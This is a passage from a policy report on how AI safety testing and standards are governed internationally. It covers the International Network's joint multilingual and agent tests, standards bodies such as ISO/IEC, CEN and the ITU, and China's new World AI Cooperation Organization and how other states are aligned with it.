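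The Network's most practical work has been joint testing. In late 2024 American, British and Singaporean testers ran a pilot on Llama 3.1, a model from the American company Meta. The next exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every other member except the United States as a participant.

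According to their technical report, the participants tested two open-weight models, which anyone can download, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. They tested in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into dropping its safeguards. Human reviewers and another language model both graded the answers. The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm, and the automated grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. An institute that tested only in English, or trusted the automated grader in every language, could therefore have overestimated how safe a model was for many of its users.

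A third exercise, which the department dates to July 2025, tested AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The same nine members took part. They gave agents tasks involving sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, more to improve their testing methods than to rank the models, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Agents are harder to test because the final answer may not show what they did to reach it. For example, an agent might book the right flight after sending the customer's passport number to the wrong company.

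In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement about evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. As UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out, evaluators should:

- decide what they are testing for before they begin;
- report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance;
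- check results for errors, for instance by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- estimate uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few scientists would dispute any of this, so the members could easily agree on it. They left five harder questions open. They had not settled whether evaluators should start from a theory of how a capability could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, or how much of a dangerous test to publish. They also disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and did not yet know how best to test a whole product rather than the model inside it.

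By July, when the Network met in Seoul, three institutes had published their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute discussed how to build realistic tests of whole systems. Canada's favoured publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as data on chemical and biological hazards or ways around a model's safeguards. France's advised evaluators to start with light tests and test further only where these find something.

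### The first guidance document

At the same time, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*. It is meant for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build, and it draws most heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the American agency CAISI. American officials had put that draft out for public comment shortly before the February agreement, and they described the agreement as reflecting many of CAISI's own efforts. Foreign experts could comment on the draft, but CAISI decided what to do with the comments. The Network's members then added their own advice, particularly on capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings to find out how much a model can do.

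The guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Evaluators are to choose among existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and check whether a benchmark is "saturated", meaning the leading models all score too highly for it to separate them, or contaminated, meaning a model may have seen the questions during training. When comparing models, evaluators should grade every answer by the same criteria, but they may prompt each model differently if they want to learn the most it can do. They should also compare the automated grades with human grades on a representative sample.

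The document does not cover most tests of dangerous behaviour. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and studies of whether a model helps users with a task more than an internet search would. It also excludes the interpretation of results. The members have therefore agreed on how to obtain scores, at least for simpler tests, but not on which scores should concern governments.

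### The formal standards bodies

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* calls it the most active and best-established body in the field. Each national delegation has one vote. The committee has published standards on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management. It works on proposals that its members approve and has no agenda of its own. It usually revises a standard every five years, although a test of AI models can become saturated much sooner. ISO and IEC sell most of the committee's standards because they depend partly on the income.

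The European Union's AI Act is binding, and two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the detailed voluntary standards meant to support it. Once the EU has recognised such a standard, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A company may prove compliance in another way, but that usually costs more and is less certain. The voting members of CEN and CENELEC are national bodies from the EU and some neighbouring countries. A Brazilian or Indian company selling in Europe may therefore have to meet standards on which its country had no vote, although CEN and CENELEC cooperate with ISO and IEC, where Brazil and India do vote.

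The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Network's guidance, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to be valid both in the test itself and outside it. This is one of the few rules about test quality with some legal force.

The ITU has also moved quickly into this area. On 16 March 2025 it approved recommendation F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), on how to benchmark the large general models that underlie many AI products. According to the ITU's summary, comparable results will help users choose products. The table of contents lists tests of understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, but not of dangerous capabilities or misuse, so this is closer to a consumer test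 than a safety test. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports in *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* that in December 2025 the ITU approved a second recommendation, F.748.77, which sets out a general framework for assessing the performance, reliability and security of such models.

Most of the ITU's other AI work concerns networks and media. In March 2026 its secretary-general counted more than 470 AI standards and related publications, including those in preparation. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists them by subject. Many cover topics such as managing mobile networks, predicting sound quality and compressing images. One group is working on security threats from AI agents and on how to verify an agent's identity.

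Chinese organisations are prominent in this work. At the ITU's AI summit in Geneva in July 2026, participants launched an international project, led by the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, to turn F.748.44 into a working test system. Stokel-Walker also reports that a coalition including Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and South Korean governments is backing two new ITU groups, on robots and on the identity of AI agents. France and South Korea therefore support work in both the Network and the ITU. Arnaud Taddei, an executive at the American company Broadcom who chairs the ITU's security study group, complained that Western executives no longer knew what the ITU was, while their Chinese counterparts had planned and organised.

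American companies have reasons other than neglect for staying away from the ITU's standards work. In 2023, Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, described criticism that the ITU's procedures were not rigorous enough and let through weak or politically motivated proposals. Some large American companies had left, which makes the problem worse because fewer experts are there to object to weak proposals.

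### What the ITU's members decided in Doha

The ITU's plenipotentiary conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Only member states decide there, while companies, engineers' organisations and civil-society groups attend as non-voting observers, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). The Internet Society wanted the ITU to study AI only within its technical remit and without repeating other bodies' work.

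The United States had helped to bring AI into the ITU's mandate. In 2022 the members adopted Resolution 214 on AI, which combined proposals from the United States, Canada and Europe. Two years later Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new resolution* (2024) proposed that the ITU's standards arm work on AI "in support of telecommunications". Before Doha the American government went much further, proposing to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout Resolution 214, remove references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant who opposed the American changes in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, described the five other proposals as modest. They came from the African states, the European states, the Arab states, Australia, and jointly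 from China, India and Vietnam.

The conference ended in consensus. According to Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, delegates agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support international AI standards, and help developing countries build the necessary skills. The ITU therefore keeps a mandate for AI standards. The announced priorities on AI do not mention governance, regulation or ethics, perhaps because the United States got part of what it wanted, or only because the organisers preferred uncontroversial language. Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the final acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The ITU posted the provisional text for authorised users only, so the engineers and campaigners who had attended without a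 vote could not readily show the public what had changed.

### Who has a seat

Counting the EU's 27 members individually, the Network covers 35 states, fewer than a fifth of the ITU's membership. About one person in seven lives in these states. China and India, neither of which is a member, together have more than twice as many people. Kenya is the only African member, and no Latin American country belongs.

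| Body | Who decides | China | India | Brazil | African states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Ten members | Outside | Outside | Outside | Kenya only |
| ISO/IEC committee SC 42 | National delegations, one vote each | Member | Member | Member | Some, including Egypt |
| CEN and CENELEC | European national bodies | No vote | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| ITU | 194 states, one vote each | Member | Member | Member | Members |

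The large developing countries thus take part where governments adopt formal standards, but not where most joint testing of advanced models takes place. India's position is particularly odd because it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, where the Network's members arranged to meet, but did not belong to the Network.

A seat does not guarantee influence either. ISO does not pay the experts who draft its standards, so their employers or national bodies cover their time and travel, which favours countries with large technology companies. At the ITU, poorer countries often depend on richer ones for training. In 2025, a Japanese-funded project trained 253 people from 16 states in AI and its standards, at workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia. Such training is useful, but it does not give a ministry enough staff to follow several committees for years. Malawi had already lost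 much of the value of its orbital allotment, partly because letters went unanswered.

African governments have used the votes they have mostly to seek access and training. In *Proposed modifications to Resolution 69* (2024), the African Telecommunication Union asked the ITU to address discriminatory access to technologies such as AI. In 2025 Egypt led negotiations on a resolution directing the ITU's development arm to provide technical help and training on AI, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. Egypt will also chair one of that arm's study groups from 2026 to 2029.

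### Whether the membership needs to be small

Governments that want to keep testing within a small group can argue that such a group works faster, has more expertise and can keep dangerous information secret. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* accepts much of the argument about speed and expertise, but rates small groups poorly on legitimacy. It compares three possible groups of countries, the first being the ten countries and the EU that signed a declaration on AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

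| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| A broad membership, as in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

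The ratings are judgements, but they are a useful check on the case for a small membership. The expertise rating stays high when China is added, so a lack of expertise cannot explain why China is outside the Network. The American wish to counter authoritarian influence explains it better. That political reason may be sound, since a government that distrusts China's intentions will not want to explain to it how it tests whether models can be used in cyberattacks. But it does not apply to India or Brazil.

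If evaluators publish a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen, they may help someone make it, and future models may learn the answers. This is a good reason to limit who sees such tests, but it does little to justify limiting who drafted the July guidance, which is public and deals mainly with existing benchmarks, many of them also public. A network could admit more members to its discussions of method and share the dangerous material with only a few.

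The Network took twenty months from its founding to publish its first guidance. In that time the ITU, with 194 member states, approved two recommendations on assessing large models. The comparison is imperfect because the ITU had begun work on the first recommendation before 2025, critics doubt the quality of the recommendations its procedures allow, and the Network also ran joint tests, which the ITU's recommendations did not require. Still, broad membership did not make the ITU slow in this case, possibly because small groups of interested members do most of its technical drafting.

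Expertise is a more serious obstacle for poorer countries, many of which have no institute able to test an advanced model. Critics of the present arrangement reply that these countries know things the incumbents' institutes do not. The Network's own results support them. Safeguards that worked in one language were weaker in another, and the testers concluded that translations needed to reflect local culture. Kenya could help with Kiswahili, but the Network tested models in Telugu, which is spoken mainly in India, and India was not a member. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who has criticised the exclusion of civil society from a UN commission on AI, makes a similar point about campaigners and aid workers, who are often the first to hear from people a system has harmed.

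Another criticism is more about power than knowledge. Whoever writes a benchmark helps decide which models count as safe, and other countries' regulators and buyers may adopt it because they have no alternative. At the Geneva summit, an interviewer asked Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, how the Global South could get more than "a performative seat at the table". She conceded that agreement among 193 states was almost impossible. Meanwhile, some states outside the Network have turned to their own bodies, including the World AI Cooperation Organization.

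After Seoul, the Network's members started working on guidance for testing agents. India and Brazil will have no vote on this guidance, although they could have voted on such a text in SC 42.

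## What are later entrants building for AI?

Governments without a seat in the International Network can now join several other bodies that deal with AI. China proposed the most ambitious, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and will host it. The UN has created a scientific panel and a yearly discussion open to all its members. Southeast Asian states have their own safety network, the BRICS countries have issued a joint statement, and India has hosted a summit.

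### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, together with a 13-point plan for governing AI. Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* later reported that President Xi Jinping and a vice foreign minister had repeated the proposal at international meetings but that there were still few details. In June 2026 the government told reporters it was speeding up the work, which the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) called a response to the Global South's wish to close the digital divide.

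Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, Indonesia sent its coordinating minister for the economy, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed at the end of the month. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and diplomats based in China signed for the other six, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

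SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists these 37 states by region in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the OECD or the European Union. National population figures put their share of the world's population at about two fifths, below the Chinese estimate of nearly half that SESEC cites. More than four in ten of the people in these states live in China. Even so, the signatories have far more people than the members of the International Network.

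On 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organisation (*全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, Xinhua, reprinted in Beijing Daily, 2026). Three days later Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that China was the first to ratify, that there were 38 founding members, and that the organisation was still in preparation (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

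### What the agreement provides

WAICO has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. All the member states make decisions together in the Council, and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects its chair at an annual plenary session, and it can create working groups and grant observer status to any other state or intergovernmental organisation.

According to Magliveras's (2026) analysis of the agreement, two thirds of WAICO's members must attend before its Council can decide anything. The Council seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 38 signatories ratified and the minimum of 26 attended, 18 could carry a decision against the other eight. China has no veto under this rule, whereas in the AIIB it can block major decisions alone. Its influence over WAICO would have to come from hosting the Secretariat, from any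 extra money it provides, and from the members' interest in Chinese models and training.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, far fewer than the Common Fund for Commodities or IRENA needed. The low threshold lets China start the organisation quickly, but possibly with very few members. With three members, two would make a quorum and could adopt a decision if both voted for it. The first members could settle the rules of procedure, the financial regulations and the scale of dues before most signatories had finished ratifying. A government that took three years to ratify could then find these rules already set, although China founded the body for later entrants.

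The Council will base each member's dues on the system of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into ten classes plus a separate one for the least developed. It may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also accept money from governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may distort the organisation's purposes. These conditions restrict what donors can ask for in return, but not how much they can give. IRENA's experience suggests that the size of gifts matters too, because it came to depend on its host government after others held back their payments.

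Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes its dues.

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian uses of AI. One of its functions is to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, so that their systems can work together. Members could all adopt ISO and IEC standards, adopt Chinese national standards, or write new ones. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the post-Soviet communications body, lists harmonising technical standards first among the main functions. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles without a further treaty. That would go well beyond aligning and coordinating, and governments that signed to get training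 would have reason to resist it.

The members undertake to address AI's risks together and to promote AI that is "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy", but the agreement's purposes and functions include no test method, risk threshold or duty to report incidents. Members may also disagree about what "safe" means. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, describes what American visitors heard at the Shanghai conference. Contacts close to China's regulators told them that safety in China means mainly information security and content control, such as keeping chatbots away from politically sensitive topics. Chinese developers generally treated safety as complying with rules on these matters, and few gave priority to the risk that advanced systems might escape human control. Some Chinese institutes do study that risk, and Xi spoke at length about keeping AI safe. The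 agreement does not specify which meaning the Secretariat would apply.

### What the organisation has done so far

WAICO has produced no standard, test or training programme of its own. In November it had one ratification and planned to have its headquarters in Shanghai. SESEC had reported earlier that the leadership was still undecided, and listed three priorities: building members' skills, matching countries that want AI systems with suppliers, and supporting the UN. Guo also spoke in November of practical cooperation and training for developing countries. In 2025 Ma had presented drafting guidelines as the organisation's first task. The treaty allows this, but it is no longer the top priority.

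In Shanghai, Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, cooperation centres with ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) and the African Union, and an AI-powered weather warning system. The training places come to 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries, but still roughly four times as many people as the ITU's Japanese-funded project trained in 2025. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) from CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, thinks WAICO so far mostly brings together work that China was already doing with individual countries.

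China's export policy could limit what the members gain. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so a ministry or university in a poor country can run and modify them cheaply. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they were under no pressure to stop publishing. The treaty gives members no right to the models, and if Beijing restricted its best ones, the organisation would be less attractive to them.

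### Fifteen institutions on one scale

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, set out in June 2026, a month before the signing, to find WAICO's place among existing institutions. They chose fifteen prominent international bodies and texts on AI and coded each one from public documents. They recorded how it admits members, on a scale from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. They also gave it up to five points for formal structure, adding a point for each of five features: a published charter, a permanent staff, a budget, rules for making decisions, and clarity about who its members are. Finally, they scored how strongly its founding text emphasised various principles, at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of these into an index:

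orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index ranges from −2 to +3. A body that fully emphasised sovereignty, development and openness but also safety would score +2, as WAICO does. The EU's AI Act scores −2.

| Body or text | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Formal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement, 2025 | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
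| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| ASEAN guide on AI governance | 0.0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| International Network | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no existing organisation combines universal membership with a programme centred on sovereignty and development. Only China's 2023 initiative combines the two, and it is a declaration, not an organisation. On a separate development scale, none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies gives the highest emphasis to closing the divide between rich and poor countries, while six of the other seven do. This supports the claim that the leading AI bodies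 have neglected what many poor countries want most.

The gap in the middle of the map is less certain. UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all, gives full emphasis to development and scores +1.0, so the gap is empty only if its boundary lies above that score. Guey and colleagues also left out the ITU, which has universal membership and a development arm, on the grounds that it is a technical agency and not a general body for governing AI. That difference matters less to a ministry that mainly wants training and standards. The index also sets safety against development, so a body that stressed both would score 0, the same as a body that stressed neither. It therefore cannot show whether WAICO would take safety seriously, only whether WAICO would emphasise development more.

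Four of the five scholars work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They acknowledge that other readers might score the same documents differently, and they have published their data so that others can try. Their score for WAICO's formal structure is out of date. In June WAICO had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, which earned it 1 out of 5. The signed agreement adds a charter, a secretariat, voting rules and a way of defining members. It also sets out how the Council will raise money, although there is no published budget. WAICO would now score 4, or 5 if a rule for collecting dues counts as a budget. That puts it above the International Network and level with the Global Partnership or even the AI Act.

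The higher score reflects provisions on paper. The Common Fund for Commodities would have scored 5 when it opened in 1989, but its main account never operated. The International Network, which scores 3, has run joint tests and published guidance.

Guey and colleagues also made three predictions so that others could check their reading. They expected WAICO's members to be mostly developing countries absent from Western-led bodies, its founding rules to impose no political test, and its membership to overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies founded in 2020. All three predictions were correct when countries signed the WAICO agreement. It sets no test of values, though the Council could still reject an applicant for political reasons. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have signed it and also belong to the Global Partnership.

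### Open to all, or a vehicle for state control?

Chinese officials present WAICO as a public good that is open to every country and supports the UN. The agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and one of the organisation's functions is to bring AI governance closer to the UN's process. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that at the conference Xi called the new body a response to the Global South and Guterres described it as a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. Guterres also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Hárs, a Hungarian scholar of international law, points out in *WAICO emerges* (2026) that the secretary-general stopped short of endorsing the organisation. The two accounts are compatible, since Guterres praised the principle without committing the UN to anything.

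The most developed criticism came before the signing, in *China's Pivot on Global AI* by Arindrajit Basu (2026), who researches cyber diplomacy at Leiden University. Basu argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control and wants its domestic approach to spread. It first did this through Chinese companies, which supply networks and facial recognition systems to many poor countries. Now it is also working on rules and institutions. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution linking AI, development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia lead a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that supports international cooperation on AI. Basu expects China to use WAICO to build agreement among friendly governments and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Training and technology would come with Chinese models that might automatically censor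 discussion of, for example, the right to protest.

The forecast about the UN is plausible, and Guey and colleagues reach a similar one from a friendlier starting point. They think WAICO will be less a rival rule-book than a "caucus with an address", where developing countries prepare a common position. The claim about control is harder to support. A country that downloads an open model can retrain it to discuss protest, if it has the staff. Basu concedes that governments restricting the internet have mostly acted for domestic reasons rather than simply copying China, and that developing countries rarely adopt the Chinese or Russian approach wholesale. He also wrote in May that they had not backed Beijing's new institutions, but two months later 37 countries had signed, including Brazil, Kenya and South Africa. Signing shows interest in WAICO but not necessarily agreement with China's ideas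 about information.

Other critics focus less on the treaty than on the habits it could form. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, argues in CEIAS's collection that an institution can convene governments, train officials and build networks until its approach is accepted as international best practice. WAICO's members could promote China's views in existing forums, so China would not need to replace them. Hárs adds that the public statements on WAICO did not mention human rights. That differs from the Western-led bodies, most of which refer to rights in their founding texts, though WAICO's agreement does mention ethical and human-centred AI. Blablová thinks critics are wrong to start by treating WAICO as a rule-making body, because Chinese standards are more likely to spread through cheap models and infrastructure than through documents.

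The members have said much less about their reasons. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, and his government sent its minister for artificial intelligence to sign. RCC, to which six of the signatories belong, welcomed a forum that considers both technologically advanced countries and those still building their digital capacity. Blablová adds a reason that governments seldom state publicly, which is that China may look like the more predictable supplier because American policy on foreign access to leading US models has changed quickly and confusingly.

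Hárs thinks that Ethiopia and Kenya had little choice but to sign, because they owe China so much for infrastructure. That is possible, but the pattern of signatures doesn't strongly support it. Only 13 African states are on SESEC's list, and Angola, Africa's largest borrower from China, is not among them. A simpler explanation, as with IRENA, is that signing cost these governments almost nothing and gave them a claim on whatever training or technology might follow. Ratification will be a better test of their interest, because it brings annual dues.

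### The UN's two new bodies

On 26 August 2025, a month after Li's proposal, the UN General Assembly created two AI institutions of its own through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and are to assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over US objections. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments in which companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. Like WAICO, both institutions deal only with civilian AI.

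The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the signing in Shanghai. Graylin and colleagues call it the first meeting of all UN members devoted to the subject. More than 1,500 groups and governments had sent submissions. Most non-governmental groups put safety first, while governments prioritised building skills and capacity. Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI to help countries with training, data and affordable computing, and more than twenty states had offered national centres for a UN-backed training network.

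WAICO's programme therefore closely resembles what governments asked for at the UN. Graylin and colleagues report two interpretations. In one, China is building a parallel institution to set standards and create dependence before the UN produces anything binding. In the other, WAICO's programme and the UN's could merge, with WAICO's training and computing serving the proposed fund. Graylin believes the first is right about China's intentions and the second about what WAICO will do. He recommends that Western governments join as observers and take part in technical work on testing, because staying away would leave the field to China. Observers would have no vote, but they would see early whether the working groups were drafting standards or arranging courses.

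Neither UN body can write binding rules, which Magliveras sees as an opening for WAICO. He argues that if WAICO produced firm rules and the UN did not, diplomats drafting a later UN text could hardly ignore WAICO's. His argument depends on members as different as Brazil and Belarus agreeing on such rules. The UN panel has a more modest advantage. Its experts come from many countries on both sides of the dispute, so their findings about a model's dangers would be harder to dismiss as American or Chinese.

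### BRICS, ASEAN and New Delhi

The BRICS group is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since admitted other members. Its leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro on 6 July 2025, twenty days before China proposed WAICO. They wanted the UN at the centre of global rules, respect for each state's sovereignty, and fair access to the technology for developing countries. Guey and colleagues give the statement the same orientation score as WAICO. A Russian commentator cited by Magliveras has described WAICO as growing out of BRICS.

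The list of signatories suggests that WAICO did not simply grow out of BRICS. Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa signed the WAICO agreement, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not on SESEC's list. India had agreed to very similar principles in Rio, so its absence from Shanghai probably has less to do with principles than with who leads the organisation. Hárs suggests two other reasons. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, used Chinese weapons in its last armed clash with India, and India tends to follow European regulation. Neither fully explains India's absence, since India and Pakistan both belong to the AIIB, and India said in its November 2025 guidelines that it saw no need for a separate AI law like Europe's.

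India also claims to speak for the Global South. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a meeting on the safety of advanced models. The organisers put development and access first. More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary closing declaration, and leading AI companies promised, among other things, to improve testing in more languages. The promise concerns a weakness the International Network found when it tested safeguards in ten languages.

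The American delegation had a different priority in New Delhi. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," said Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, meaning everything from chips to applications. Basu contrasts this with China's language of development and sees an opportunity for Beijing. But during the summit India joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on the supply of chips and other AI inputs, and a few months later it stayed away from Shanghai.

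Southeast Asian governments have tried to avoid depending on either power. ASEAN's leaders backed an ASEAN AI Safety Network at their summit in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025, and Malaysia, which chaired the association that year, offered to host the secretariat. The network is meant to help members share research, training and ways of testing AI systems. Its name and aims resemble those of the International Network, but its members' technical abilities vary widely. Singapore already runs an institute that tests advanced models, while Laos and Timor-Leste have few specialists who could do this work. The ASEAN network will therefore probably spend its first years training regulators and adapting existing tests to local languages and laws. It will work alongside ASEAN's voluntary guide on AI governance, which scores 0 on the orientation index, between the Western bodies and WAICO.

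### Who belongs to what

A government can take part in more than one of these bodies. The Global Dialogue is open to all UN members, and the table shows where eight countries stand on the other bodies.

| Country | WAICO agreement | International Network | ASEAN | BRICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Signed and ratified | No | No | Member |
| Brazil | Signed | No | No | Member |
| Kenya | Signed | Member | No | No |
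| Indonesia | Signed | No | Member | Member |
| Malaysia | Signed | No | Member | Partner |
| Singapore | No | Member | Member | No |
| India | No | No | No | Member |
| United States | No | Member | No | No |

Kenya is the only country on SESEC's list that also belongs to the International Network. It takes part in the Network's joint tests and may get training and cheaper technology through WAICO. The two offer different things, so Kenya has had no reason so far to give up either. Its position would become awkward if WAICO began to issue its own test methods, or if other Network members hesitated to share sensitive material with a government working closely with China.

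The overlap is wider in Southeast Asia, where seven ASEAN states have signed the WAICO agreement: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar and Vietnam. Singapore, Thailand, the Philippines and Timor-Leste are not on SESEC's list. Hárs attributes the Philippines' absence to its dispute with China over the South China Sea but finds Thailand's puzzling, since the Thai and Chinese governments are on very good terms. Singapore is the only ASEAN state in the International Network, where it helped lead the language tests.

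A government that signed the WAICO agreement will thus host the ASEAN network, while the network's most experienced member, Singapore, belongs to the International Network. When members choose how to test a model in Malay or Vietnamese, they can start from the methods Singapore helped to develop. WAICO has no comparable methods to offer them yet.

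## Would such coalitions strengthen or fragment AI safety standards?

None of the new bodies outside the International Network has yet published a safety test for advanced AI, so the hopes and fears about them are forecasts. The older cases help check these forecasts, because officials once expressed many of the same hopes and fears about a Chinese-led bank, a UN agency whose members were mostly poor countries, and a second energy agency.

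### How more members could improve the rules

A test method protects more people when more governments use it. The International Network's guidance is public, so WAICO's members could adopt it without permission. The AIIB similarly borrowed the World Bank's safeguards, but its European shareholders had demanded that. WAICO has no comparable group of members to insist on the Network's methods, though its Secretariat might still copy them because writing new ones requires scarce specialists.

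The number of members is a poor guide to what a rule achieves. IRENA attracted 171 members partly because membership commits them to so little. The liner code had plenty of ratifications but could not take effect without the countries that had large fleets. For advanced AI, the small group of companies that train the models is the equivalent of those fleets. WAICO has an advantage over the G77 of the 1970s because its member China is home to many of those companies.

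More members would also mean tests in more languages, and the Network has already found that safeguards vary from one language to another. Governments in WAICO and the ASEAN network could add Khmer, Lao, Kazakh or Amharic, with reviewers who know how a local fraudster would phrase a request. This is probably the most valuable thing they could offer the Network, but it needs paid staff. An institute without reviewers could join and contribute no tests, much as Malawi held an orbital position but did not answer the ITU's letters.

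Shared training has tended to last. The ITU's development sector has taught officials since 1992, and no incumbent has had much reason to oppose it. For safety, the content of the training matters more than the number of trainees. If safety mainly means content control, as American visitors heard in Shanghai, a newly trained regulator may know how to check a chatbot for banned political topics but not how to test whether it would help someone hack a hospital.

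Finally, rival bodies may push incumbents to admit others. The IEA and the World Bank made small concessions of this kind after IRENA and the AIIB appeared, though other causes may explain them. Incumbents have also responded by moving negotiations to another forum, as rich countries did over patents. The Network is more likely to admit India or Brazil than China, because NIST aims to counter authoritarian influence.

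### How they could pull the rules apart

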